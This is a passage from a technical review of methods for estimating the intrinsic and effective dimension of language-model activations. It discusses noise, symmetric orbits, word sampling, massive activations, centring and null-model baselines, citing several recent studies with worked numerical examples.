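Schulte and Rügamer also looked for what does make the estimates rise, and this part of their work doesn't depend on the theorem. In the language models, the distances between neighbouring activations grow from layer to layer. In the early layers, the first and second neighbours move away by about as much as the 32nd and 64th do, which pushes the ratios of distances towards one. If a point's first two neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, their ratio is 1.10, and the point contributes to the estimate as if the dimension were about 10. Adding 10 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.05, as if the dimension were about 20.

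The ambient dimension is 4,096 at every layer of these models, so it can't explain a change in the estimates between layers. The average cosine similarity between activations also stays nearly constant, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. The lengths of the activations do grow with depth, and they closely follow the neighbour distances. But length can't be the whole explanation, because doubling every activation doubles every distance and leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. In convolutional networks, the lengths mostly shrink with depth, even where the estimates rise.

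The entropy of the eigenvalues did match the ID estimates. At each layer, Schulte and Rügamer centred the activations, computed the matrix of inner products between all pairs, and took the entropy of its normalised eigenvalues. The matrix's nonzero eigenvalues are proportional to those of the covariance matrix, so this is the same quantity H whose exponential served earlier as an effective dimension. In all three language models, H rises strongly in the early layers and falls later, a pattern they call strikingly similar to that of the ID estimates. H and the ID estimates are also strongly connected in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They propose that the "ID" curves mostly reflect how the variance is spread over linear directions.

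If they are right, a dimension gap compares two summaries of the same eigenvalues, and its size has little to do with curvature. But they compare only the shapes of the two curves, and leave a formula for converting one quantity into the other to future work.

In general, entropy doesn't determine the estimate. The 50-frequency curve and its matching Gaussian cloud have identical entropy, yet with 10,000 points TwoNN gives about 1 for the curve and, by a rough calculation, about 50 for the cloud. The estimators can therefore detect structure that the eigenvalues don't reflect, if it is visible at the distance between neighbours. A close match between the estimates and entropy across layers suggests that most of what the estimators detect in real activations isn't structure of this kind. This isn't proof, because a layer with more independently varying features would have both higher entropy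 and a higher true dimension.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with shuffled sentences is the best evidence against the proposal. Shuffling the words spread the variance over more directions, as measured by the 99% PCA dimension, but lowered the ID estimate. If the estimate simply followed the spread of variance, it should have risen. However, the PCA dimension depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues and entropy depends on them much less, so shuffling could conceivably raise the PCA dimension while lowering the entropy. The result would then be consistent with the proposal. Computing the entropy of the shuffled activations would be an easy test.

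### Noise can make a circle look 19-dimensional

Estimates are too low when there are too few points in many dimensions, and too high when there is noise around a low-dimensional shape. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) calibrated the estimators on spheres of known dimension, from 1 to 8, before using them to estimate the intrinsic dimension of small networks with 32 units per layer. Each test used 500 points in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set beforehand, so Adly marked all the intrinsic dimension measurements as unreliable and drew no conclusions from them.

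The error is about as large as one would expect from the noise. If the spheres have radius 1 and every coordinate receives an independent error of 0.05, the noise alone puts two points about 0.05 × √64, or 0.4, apart. On a one-dimensional sphere, which is a circle, neighbours among 500 points are on average only 0.013 apart without noise. Most of the distance between neighbours therefore comes from the noise, which has 32 dimensions, and TwoNN underestimates that number. On an eight-dimensional sphere, neighbours are about 0.6 apart without noise, so the same noise should distort the estimate much less.

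Schulte and Rügamer's test on a ball had no noise, and the ambient dimension barely affected the estimates. Noise in every coordinate makes the ambient dimension matter, because each extra coordinate adds to the distances between points. In a language model, any small variation spread over thousands of coordinates could have this effect.

Adly's study is an exploratory preprint by a single researcher, and its sphere data sets are far smaller than those in the language-model work. Its practical lesson still holds, and others have reached it on a larger scale. In *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Tempczyk et al. (2026) found that accuracy on simple manifolds doesn't carry over to other data, and that leading methods for estimating dimension around individual points fail under targeted stress tests.

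### Evenly spaced points

TwoNN can fail even on noiseless data from a one-dimensional curve. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 evenly spaced points along a helix, a spiral curve in three dimensions. As they added points, the TwoNN estimate diverged, and MLE failed to recover the correct dimension of 1.

Both estimators assume that the points are scattered independently at random. On the helix, the two nearest neighbours of every interior point are one step away on either side, so the ratio of their distances is exactly 1 and its logarithm is 0. The two end points have a ratio of about 2. The likelihood formula then gives N / (2 log 2), or about 144 dimensions for 200 points and twice that for 400. Facco and colleagues' default of discarding the largest ratios would also remove the end points, leaving no usable data. MLE with 20 neighbours is much more accurate,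 but its estimate settles at about 1.2 however many points there are.

Mordacq and colleagues use a different estimator, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. For n points on a d-dimensional manifold, its total length grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d). On the helix, the tree runs from point to point along the curve, so its length barely changes as n grows, which gives an exponent of 0 and d = 1. To estimate d, one computes the tree for samples of several sizes, plots the logarithm of its length against log n, and calculates d = 1/(1 − m) from the slope m.

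At the dimensions that matter for language models, a small error in this method's slope becomes a large error in the dimension, because a true dimension of 20 gives a slope of 0.95 and 30 gives 0.967. Mordacq and colleagues mainly use the estimate to predict quality. Across 33 image models trained without labels, lower estimates went with higher accuracy on later tasks, with a rank correlation of about −0.8, so the estimate is useful whether or not it is the dimension of a manifold.

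### Finite orbits

The same failure affects a class of symmetric data sets, including some that neural networks learn. In *Symmetry without a manifold*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) studied addition modulo a prime p, in which a network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and returns the remainder of their sum after division by p. The known exact solutions place each number n at a point whose coordinates are cosines and sines of multiples of 2πn/p, so the p points are evenly spaced along a winding curve. Adding 1 to every number rotates each cosine-sine pair, which moves every point onto the next one and changes no distances.

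Such a set is an orbit, meaning that for any two of its points, some distance-preserving map takes one to the other and the whole set to itself. Kam and colleagues prove that TwoNN can't work on a finite orbit. A map that takes x to y also takes the distances from x to the distances from y, so every point has the same nearest distance, the same second-nearest distance and the same ratio between them. TwoNN estimates dimension by fitting a line to the distribution of these ratios, which it can't do when they are all equal.

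For modular addition the common ratio is exactly 1, because the points n + t and n − t are always equally far from n. The estimate is then zero divided by zero, and using a larger p or different frequencies does not change this.

A small amount of noise makes the ratios unequal, and TwoNN returns a number again. But the first two neighbours were equally far away before the noise, so the difference between them is proportional to the noise level ε, and so is the logarithm of their ratio. The estimate is the inverse of that logarithm, so it is proportional to 1/ε. Kam and colleagues confirmed this for p = 47, and gave a continuous torus (the surface of a doughnut) the same treatment with 1,500 random points:

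| Noise per coordinate | 47 points, one frequency | Torus, one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 65 | 2.07 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 3.75 |

With all 23 frequencies, the estimate for the orbit was about 3,000 at the lowest noise level. The estimate is not stable over any range of noise levels, so it reflects the noise rather than the orbit's dimension.

The torus is as symmetric as the orbit, since rotations can carry any of its points onto any other, but a random sample of it lacks that symmetry. The sampled points fall at irregular distances from one another, and a rotation moves them to places where the sample has no points. Their distance ratios follow the Pareto law that TwoNN assumes, with an exponent of 2, even without added noise. Noise affects the estimate only when it is comparable to the spacing between points, which is why the estimate drifts upwards at 0.1. Sampling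 the torus on a regular grid would produce a finite orbit, and the estimator would fail again.

A small sample isn't the cause either. With only 47 random points on the torus, Kam and colleagues got an average estimate of 2.01, with a standard deviation of 0.34 between draws. TwoNN was also accurate on flat sets of dimension 1 to 8 with 2,000 points each. Its largest error was an estimate of 7.50 for the 8-dimensional set.

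Trained networks show the same problem. For p = 47, a network with 64 hidden units answered every test question correctly, and TwoNN estimated the dimension of its learned number embeddings as 68, although they have only 64 coordinates.

Ordinary text doesn't produce exact orbits, so this failure probably has little effect on the estimates from the Pile or from Wikipedia. It matters more for small, regular sets of concepts. Seven weekdays evenly spaced around a circle form a finite orbit, and so would the twelve months. Prompts made by filling a template with each member of such a set are likely to share some of its regularity. This objection doesn't apply to Engels and colleagues' circles, because they found them by other means and tested them by changing the activations.

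Before interpreting an estimate as a dimension, Kam and colleagues recommend looking at the distribution of the distance ratios and checking whether the estimate stays stable as the scale of the added noise changes. Their torus passes both checks and their orbit fails both. But a high-dimensional ball with too few points would also pass, because its ratios closely follow a Pareto law, though with too low an exponent, and a little noise hardly changes them. With 5,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the ball would pass both checks even though the estimate would be about a fifth of the true dimension.

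## How the choice of text, sample size and distance scale changes the result

The gap between PCA dimension and intrinsic dimension (ID) depends on how researchers gathered the activations, because both measurements do. Choosing different final words can reverse which of two IDs is larger, and a few unusual tokens can cut a PCA dimension from thousands to one.

### Neighbours that share a word

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco varied only the number of distinct final words in a set of passages. They cut passages of up to four sentences from Wikipedia so that each ended on a chosen noun, and took the activation at that noun. Every data set had N = 10,000 passages. The number of distinct nouns, n, ran from 1 to 10,000 in eleven steps, so each noun ended m = N/n passages. The text before the noun differed in every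 passage.

One study used GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension (ID) in eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B. At each scale k, from 16 to 512, GRIDE compared a point's distance to its kth nearest neighbour with its distance to neighbour number k/2. At every scale, the data sets split into a low-ID group with few nouns and a high-ID group with many nouns. Adding nouns lowered the estimate in the low group, but in the high group it raised the estimate until it levelled off.

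Counting neighbours explains where the split falls:

1. Assume that activations of the same word in different contexts lie closer together than activations of different words.
2. Each point's m − 1 nearest neighbours then share its word.
3. If k is less than m, neighbours k/2 and k both share the word, and the estimate describes how one word's activation varies with its context.
4. If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours end on other words, and the estimate describes how the words lie relative to one another.
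5. In between, the nearer neighbour shares the word and the farther one doesn't, so the estimate mixes the two geometries. The mixing starts at m = k, which means n = N/k.

With N = 10,000 and k = 128, mixing starts at about 78 nouns. Each noun then ends about 128 passages, so a point has 127 neighbours that share its noun, and its 128th neighbour ends on another. The 64th neighbour leaves the word at about 156 nouns. In the experiment, the data set with 50 nouns therefore measured variation within words, the one with 250 nouns measured variation between words, and the one with 100 nouns mixed the two. The same rule gives these limits at the other scales:

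| Neighbour number k | Nouns at which mixing starts | Nouns at which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 32 | 313 | 625 |
| 64 | 156 | 313 |
| 128 | 78 | 156 |
| 256 | 39 | 78 |
| 512 | 20 | 39 |

The rule has no fitted parameters, and it correctly predicted where the transition came in all eight models. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales fell on top of one another and rose through k/m = 1. The result was the same with the MLE estimator and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names. They also checked the clustering assumption. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours shared its word. By the last layer, this share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the data sets with the most nouns, still far above chance.

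Osman and colleagues conjecture that, within words, fewer nouns give a higher ID because more passages per noun show more of the noun's variation. Differences in the number of points per noun could produce the same ordering even if the true dimension stayed the same. For example, if each noun's activations form a 50-dimensional Gaussian cloud, a rough calculation at k = 128 gives an estimate of about 27 for one noun with 10,000 passages, and about 10 for each of fifty nouns with 200 passages.

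### Nouns, prepositions and ordinary text

A difference in ID between word types can come from the number of distinct words sampled rather than from the words' meanings. Osman and colleagues estimated the ID of nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B at k = 128, using 10,000 passages ending on each type of word. Nouns had the higher ID at almost every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 distinct nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 25 words of each type and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher ID.

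The counting rule explains the reversal. In the unmatched sample, each noun ended about four passages on average, and each preposition about 230. At k = 128, the estimate for nouns therefore reflected differences between words, while the estimate for prepositions mostly reflected variation within words. After matching, both estimates reflected variation within words. The matched result suggests that a preposition's activation varies in more ways with its context than a noun's does, but it doesn't show which type would have the higher ID between words.

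Ordinary text is harder to classify because some words are thousands of times as common as others. Suppose passages end on arbitrary words, and word frequencies follow Zipf's law over a vocabulary of 50,000. In a sample of 10,000 passages, the most common word would end about 880 and the hundredth most common about 9. If activations cluster by word, as they did for nouns, about 58% of points would share their word with their two nearest neighbours, the only neighbours TwoNN uses. With k = 16 neighbours, about 40% of points would be in the within-word case, and with k = 128, about 21%.

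A single estimate on ordinary text can therefore average two different geometries, in proportions that depend on k. Varying k to find a scale where the estimate is stable also changes these proportions. Collecting more data changes them too, because the transition between the geometries depends on N/k. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 50,000 passages moves the transition as much as dividing k by five.

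### One peak that survives and one that doesn't

In Osman and colleagues' experiment, the rise and fall of ID across layers was fairly stable, with a peak in the middle layers at every scale, both within words and between them. A single noun in 10,000 different contexts also gives this peak, so varied final words can't be its cause. Osman and colleagues interpret the peak as a property of how the model organises its activations, and suggest that the same pattern repeats in small and large parts of the space.

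The peak's survival is good evidence against one artefact, but it doesn't show that the true dimension rises. If intrinsic dimension estimates mostly follow the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, as Schulte and Rügamer propose, a rise in entropy could produce the peak in both cases. Osman and colleagues also used only English Wikipedia text.

Data sets at the transition, where a point has about as many neighbours sharing its word as the estimator uses (k), had a second, sharper peak in the later layers. In the early layers, neighbours sharing the point's word make up the neighbourhood and the estimate is low. In the later layers the clusters loosen, the k nearest neighbours start to include other words, and the estimate jumps towards the between-word value. Osman and colleagues call the second peak an artefact because it comes from a change in which points the estimator compares. Repeating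 the measurement at half and double k would expose such a peak, because the transition would move to a data set with a different number of words.

### Participation ratios from small samples

Small samples also distort the effective dimension. Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of PR is too low, and their correction follows from another way of writing PR. Let x and y be two independent activations with the average activation subtracted. Then

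PR = (average of |x|²)² / average of (x · y)².

With N activations, the usual calculation averages (x · y)² over all N² pairs, including the pairs of each activation with itself. If every activation has length L, each self-pair contributes L⁴, while a pair of different activations contributes only L⁴/PR on average. Self-pairs make up 1/N of all pairs, so the average is about L⁴(1/N + 1/PR), and

1/PR(estimated) ≈ 1/N + 1/PR.

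Chun and colleagues' full formula has another term, 1/Q, for experiments that record only Q of a much larger number of units, as brain recordings do. Researchers can record every unit of a language model, so N is usually the main concern. Here is the effect on two earlier examples, the 1/i spectrum with a PR of 48 and the sparse code with a PR of 909:

| Number of activations | Estimate when PR is 48 | Estimate when PR is 909 |
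|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 47 |
| 500 | 44 | 323 |
| 10,000 | 48 | 833 |

With 50 activations, a nineteenfold difference in PR shrinks to a twofold one. The bias is negligible when PR is much smaller than the number of activations, so it can't explain the low PR that Lee and colleagues found with 10,000 sentences. The formula assumes independent activations, and for successive tokens of the same answers, the estimated PR can be much lower than the formula predicts.

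Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator leaves out self-pairs, including those in the terms that come from subtracting the average, so it needs at least four activations. A small bias remains because the estimate is a ratio of two averages. On simulated data with 50 dimensions and added noise, the estimator returned about 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

They then tested the correction on Llama 3 (D = 4,096), using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They took the last token's activation, estimated PR separately for each language and averaged the results. The uncorrected estimate was far too low for small samples, while the corrected one barely depended on the number of sentences. Leaving out repeated inputs accounted for nearly all of the improvement. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected PR still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, but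 the corrected PR showed finer differences between layers.

This test shows that the corrected estimate is stable, but it can't show that the estimate is right because nobody knows the true PR of Llama 3's activations. The result also applies only to the kind of text in the sample. Pooling the nine languages could give a different PR, because the activations would then also vary along directions that separate the languages.

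Chun and colleagues also use the correction to estimate local dimension by computing PR only from points within a small distance of each activation. In a simulation with noise, this recovered the true local dimension as the distance shrank, while TwoNN gave a large overestimate. But the method needs two noisy recordings of the same inputs to resist noise, and a language model doesn't normally provide these.

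### A few coordinates with huge values

A large sample does not protect the PCA dimension from outliers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, took the activations of English words in full sentences and counted the principal components needed for 90% of the variance:

| Model | D | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
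| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

The collapse to one component coincides with enormous values in a few coordinates. The largest value is about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but stays around 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Sun and colleagues call these values massive activations in earlier work, summarised in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). There are typically fewer than ten, and they can appear as early as the first layer. They stay roughly constant through most of the network and shrink in the last few layers, which fits the recovery of the PCA dimension there.

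A single token in the sample can sharply lower the measured dimension. Suppose that 1,535 of the model's 1,536 coordinates have variance 1, and the remaining one is 8,000 for one activation in 10,000 and zero for the rest. Its variance is about 6,400, or 81% of the total, and PR falls from about 1,500 to 1.5. If the coordinate is 8,000 for one activation in 100, it accounts for 99.8% of the variance and the 99% PCA dimension is 1. Several coordinates that are huge on the same tokens still form only one direction.

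These values are especially common on the first token of the text. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), the first token's activation vector can grow 1,000 to 10,000 times longer within the first few layers, and the entropy of the representation drops at the same layers. The paper proves that a vector so much longer than the others must create one dominant direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the effect to a single layer, after which the first token's activation is nearly the same for every input.

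The choice of tokens may therefore explain much of the difference between models. Llama models normally put a special marker before the text, so the marker has the huge values and no word in the sample does. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally have no such marker, so the first word has the huge values and could be in the sample. Lee and colleagues found large PCA dimensions for Pythia using only the last token, which fits this explanation, though their stricter 99% threshold could account for some of the difference. Repeating Li and Subramani's count without the first word of each sentence would test this directly.

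A layer with a PCA dimension of 1 can still hold more than one piece of information. Li and Subramani trained linear probes to recognise a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. The probes were right 97% of the time at the middle layer of both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, even though that layer had a PCA dimension of 1 in Pythia and about 2,000 in Llama. The inflection must therefore be readable from directions that carry little of Pythia's variance.

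Outliers on a few tokens barely affect a nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension (ID), because the other activations keep the same neighbours. The ID could then be 20 while the PCA dimension is 1, so the PCA dimension would be smaller than the ID instead of larger. Dropping the outliers could make the PCA dimension a hundred times the ID again, even though the model is the same.

### Centring and the choice of distance

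Researchers usually subtract the average activation before computing the covariance. Skipping this step can change PR nearly as much as an outlier can. If Pythia's activations had equal length, their average cosine similarity of about 0.8 would put about 80% of their squared length along the average activation, and PR without centring couldn't exceed 1/0.8², or about 1.6. Chun and colleagues also distinguish subtracting each unit's average over inputs from subtracting each input's average over units. The two generally give different values of PR, and only the first measures how activations vary between inputs.

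Subtracting the same vector from every activation doesn't change the straight-line distances between them, or the TwoNN and GRIDE estimates based on those distances. It does change cosine distances, which depend on the angle at the origin. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* found that straight-line distances between prompts generally grew with depth, even for random tokens, and mostly reflected the growing lengths of the activations. Differences in topic became visible with centred cosine distance.

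The choice can also change the ID estimate. In the sparse-code example, scaling all activations to the same length would stop the shortest ones from being most points' nearest neighbours and so change the estimate, even though the features would be the same.

### What a reported dimension gap needs to state

Readers can interpret a dimension gap only if the report gives:

- The measures on both sides, including the variance threshold for a PCA dimension, and whether the gap is a ratio or a difference.
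- The number of activations and the number of separate passages they came from, with both measures computed on the same activations. Repeating them on half of the passages shows whether they have settled.
- The source of the text, the token positions used and the number of distinct tokens at those positions. The share of a point's neighbours with the same token shows whether the ID describes variation within words or between them.
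- The neighbour numbers behind the ID estimate, and the estimates at several other scales, including those where it isn't stable.
- The type of centring, the distance used and any rescaling of the activations.
- The share of variance on the largest principal component, and the effective dimension with and without outlier coordinates and first tokens.

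## What comparison with null data can show

If 1,800 activations were pure noise filling all 768 dimensions of a model evenly, TwoNN would return an intrinsic dimension (ID) of about 150, by a rough calculation. If the variance of the noise fell off with a long tail, it would return between 30 and 60, depending on how fast the tail fell. Mabrok instead compares the ID peaks of 19 to 22 with the model's width, of which they are 1 to 3%. An ID of 20 is about 40 times lower than the width, but only 1.5 to 3 times lower than the estimate for long-tailed noise.

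A null comparison replaces the width with a baseline of this kind:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the TwoNN estimate.
2. Fit a null model to the activations. It should share some of their properties and lack the structure in question.
3. Draw many artificial clouds from the null, each with as many points as the real one.
4. Compute the statistic on every artificial cloud with the same settings.
5. See where the real value falls. If it lies outside all of 1,000 artificial values, chance under the null would produce so extreme a value about once in a thousand times.

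In step 3, drawing the null from a Gaussian with the sample's covariance makes the real data look too high-dimensional by comparison. A finite sample has a lower participation ratio (PR) than the distribution it came from, and drawing new points from the sample's covariance lowers PR again. For the sparse code from earlier, PR falls from 909 to 833 in a sample of 10,000 points and to 769 in a surrogate drawn from that sample. Multiplying the centred data matrix by a random rotation that mixes the N activations and keeps their mean at zero avoids this problem, because it preserves the sample covariance exactly.

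### What each null keeps and destroys

| Null | Keeps | Destroys | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | Number of points, width, total variance | Every difference between directions | The cloud has some structure, possibly only unequal variances |
| Gaussian with the same covariance | Average and covariance, so also PR and PCA dimension | Bending, clusters, sparsity, unusual lengths | Structure beyond the covariance, of either kind |
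| Each coordinate shuffled independently across activations | The distribution of each coordinate | All relations between coordinates | The coordinates depend on one another |
| Shuffled text | The words and the trained model | Word order, and with it the covariance of the activations | The model responds to word order |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the text | Everything learned | Training shaped the geometry |
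| Fitted sparse code | Feature directions, frequencies and strengths | Dependence between features | The features do not vary separately, as a manifold would predict |
| Fitted manifold model | A smooth surface with a chosen number of coordinates, plus noise | Variation that needs more coordinates | More freedom than the surface allows, as a distributed code would predict |

Results from shuffling coordinates are easy to misread because the test can reject the null even when the data have no curvature and no features. For example, a flat Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions with a 1/i spectrum, rotated at random so that no coordinate is special, has a PR of 48. Shuffling each coordinate separately across samples makes the coordinates independent, and their variances are roughly equal, so PR rises to about 3,900 and the test rejects overwhelmingly. The test has detected only correlations between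 coordinates, which nearly any unequal spectrum produces in activations without privileged axes.

The controls language-model researchers have used are shuffled text and untrained networks. Lee and colleagues found that shuffling lowers the ID, and Cheng and colleagues found that the ID peak is missing at the start of Pythia's training. Both results tie the geometry to what the model has learned about language. Neither shows whether the learned geometry is a surface or a sum of features, since training should matter under either reading.

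*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* describes a control that randomly shuffles the token order within each trajectory, then recomputes the trajectory's ID and its information volume, a measure of spread. Both quantities treat the trajectory as an unordered set of points, so if the shuffle only reordered the recorded activations, it couldn't have changed either number and wasn't a real control. Running the model again on shuffled tokens would be a real test.

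### Three clouds with known answers

The curve with 50 frequencies, the Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, and the sparse code (10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, 20 active per point) show what these nulls can and can't tell apart. The table gives rough TwoNN estimates for 10,000 noise-free points:

| | Curve | Gaussian cloud | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud itself | 1 | 50 | 90 |
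| Isotropic noise of the same width | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Gaussian with the same covariance | 50 | 50 | 190 |
| Coordinates shuffled independently | 60 | 50 | 190 |

The estimated ID is lower than that of a covariance-matched Gaussian for both the curve and the sparse code. So a significantly lower ID alone doesn't tell us which of the two we have, even though the curve has a single degree of freedom and the sparse code has ten thousand features. The size of the shortfall is a better clue here (a factor of 50 for the curve and 2 for the sparse code), but noise or a smaller sample would shrink the curve's shortfall.

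The sparse code fails the Gaussian test because a few short activations are the nearest neighbours of nearly every point, not because of its features. A null that keeps each activation's length and randomises its direction would also come out near 90. A cloud can therefore fail the test just because its lengths vary more than a Gaussian's, so this length-matched null is worth adding before interpreting a rejection.

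Explained variance also needs a baseline. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which has no features, keeping only the 20 coordinates of each point that are largest in magnitude and setting the rest to zero preserves 65% of the variance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that explains 65% of the variance with few active directions is therefore remarkable only if it explains much less on a Gaussian with the same covariance.

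Null data can support one reading over the other only if they are generated from the rival reading. If the claim is that the curve is a manifold, the rival is a sparse code, which could be fitted with, say, 101 directions evenly spaced along the loop. Each point on the curve activates neighbouring directions. The null data are artificial points made by switching the same directions on independently, at the same rates. When two directions are on in an artificial point, they are neighbours in only 2% of cases. The artificial points contain many combinations that never occur in the real data, so the sparse code fails to reproduce them.

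The alternative to the sparse code is a smooth surface with, say, 20 coordinates. A flexible enough model can fit such a surface through every activation in its training data, so the test has to use new activations. A new activation from the sparse code has a length of about 4.5 and lies about 4.9 units from its nearest neighbour among 10,000 others, so a surface fitted to the others need not pass close to it. A new point on the curve lies 0.07 units from its nearest neighbour, and a fitted one-dimensional surface would pass almost exactly through it.

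The results of both tests depend on how flexible the null model is. A sparse code with 1,000 directions spaced along the curve can explain 99.7% of the variance using only one direction at a time. Its artificial points never combine directions incorrectly, so they land on the curve and the test doesn't reject the null. Similarly, a "manifold" with hundreds of coordinates can imitate a sparse code. An analyst therefore has to fix the size of the null model in advance or compare models of several sizes on held-out data. If the tests rejected both null models at every reasonable size, the obvious next model to fit would be a sum of small manifolds.

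Nobody seems to have run this pair of tests on a language model, though the parts exist. SAEs are sparse codes that one can sample from, and the regions that Shafran and colleagues fitted form a probability model of activations. They compared how well the methods find useful directions, but didn't test whether artificial activations sampled from one method's model could be distinguished from real ones.

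### A flat cloud with a language model's dimension gap

Published work also doesn't seem to report the ID of language-model activations alongside the ID of a Gaussian with the same covariance. This is the most basic missing comparison, and rough calculations suggest it could matter a great deal.

Lee and colleagues' main result was that the PCA dimension grows in proportion to the width D while the ID stays in the tens. The table shows what a perfectly flat Gaussian cloud would give with 10,000 points, if the variance of its ith direction falls as a power of i:

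| Variance of direction i | D | PR | 99% PCA dimension | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i | 1,024 | 34 | 950 | 75 |
| 1/i | 4,096 | 48 | 3,750 | 100 |
| 1/i^1.25 | 1,024 | 11 | 830 | 49 |
| 1/i^1.25 | 4,096 | 13 | 2,990 | 56 |
| 1/i^1.5 | 1,024 | 5.4 | 520 | 34 |
| 1/i^1.5 | 4,096 | 5.5 | 1,230 | 36 |

The TwoNN column estimates dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. When the spectrum is steep, those neighbours are close to the point in the few directions that carry most of the variance, and the many low-variance directions add a nearly constant amount to every distance. The estimate is therefore far below the true dimension, which is D in every row, and barely changes when D quadruples.

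For the middle spectrum, each extra coordinate adds 0.70 to the PCA dimension and about 0.002 to the TwoNN estimate. On ordinary and coherent text, Lee and colleagues measured changes per coordinate of 0.36 to 0.81 in the PCA dimension and −0.0003 to 0.0023 in the ID. A flat cloud with a suitable spectrum would therefore also give a stable ID in the tens, which looked like the strongest remaining evidence for a low-dimensional surface. This does not show that the activations are flat.

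The results for shuffled sentences are harder to explain with a flat cloud. Within this family of spectra, a slower fall-off raises both the PCA dimension and the ID estimate, whereas shuffling raised one and lowered the other. Lee and colleagues already have the covariance matrices, so they could draw Gaussian samples with those covariances and run TwoNN on each to check whether the real spectra explain the difference.

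### Testing token embeddings against a smooth surface

The best-known formal test of the manifold hypothesis in language models applies to the embedding table, which holds one fixed vector for each token, before any layer has processed it. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the null hypothesis that each token has a smooth, gently curved neighbourhood. They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of each token. On a d-dimensional surface, this count grows as r to the power d, so its logarithm plotted against log r is a straight line with slope d.

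If the slope changes significantly at some radius, the test rejects a manifold at that token. A weaker null, which they call a fibre bundle, allows for a surface thickened by extra dimensions. There the slope may fall once r exceeds the thickness, but it may not rise, and a rise rejects this null as well. They tested every token in four models:

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Chance level at 0.001, uncorrected | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
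|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected the fibre-bundle null at 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia. Several of these tokens have two meanings or roles, such as "affect" and "monitor", which fits an older idea that words with several senses sit where pieces of the surface meet.

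The fourth column, which is not from the paper, shows how many tokens a threshold of 0.001 would flag by chance without correction for multiple testing. The observed counts are close to these numbers. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If the counts use the corrected p-values, chance should produce almost no rejections and the counts are meaningful. If the correction was applied only to the smallest p-values, most of the flagged tokens could be false positives. Even then, the smallest p-value in each model (between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷) would be about 0.01 or less after multiplication by the number of tokens, so each model probably has at least one irregular spot, if the test is well calibrated.

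A rejection is still weak evidence for a distributed code. Robinson and colleagues point out that the test can't identify an alternative, and that a sharply bent manifold fails it too. On the 50-frequency curve, for example, the slope is 1 up to a radius of about 9.4. Between 9.4 and 11.1, the share of points within the radius jumps from about 2% to 100%, and the slope rises to about 24. The test therefore rejects both nulls, even though the curve is a one-dimensional manifold. To avoid this, Robinson and colleagues test only radii below a limit based on how sharply the surface bends, which they estimate by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

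### Short rows near the origin

A cluster of unusually short vectors is a simpler explanation for the wide spread of dimensions in the small-radius column. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) found that most embedding tables contain such a cluster close to the origin. In high dimensions, two ordinary tokens of length ρ are nearly perpendicular, so they lie about 1.41ρ apart, but each is only about ρ from the short vectors. A typical token's two nearest neighbours are therefore both short vectors at almost the same distance, which inflates the dimension estimate.

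Quemy removed the shortest 10% of vectors from each of eleven tables and compared the result with removing 10% at random, which serves as the null for the act of deletion itself. Here are some of the estimates, using five neighbours:

| Model | D | Full table | Without the shortest 10% | Without a random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 10 | 37 |
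| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 | 5,376 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 63 | 20 | 67 |
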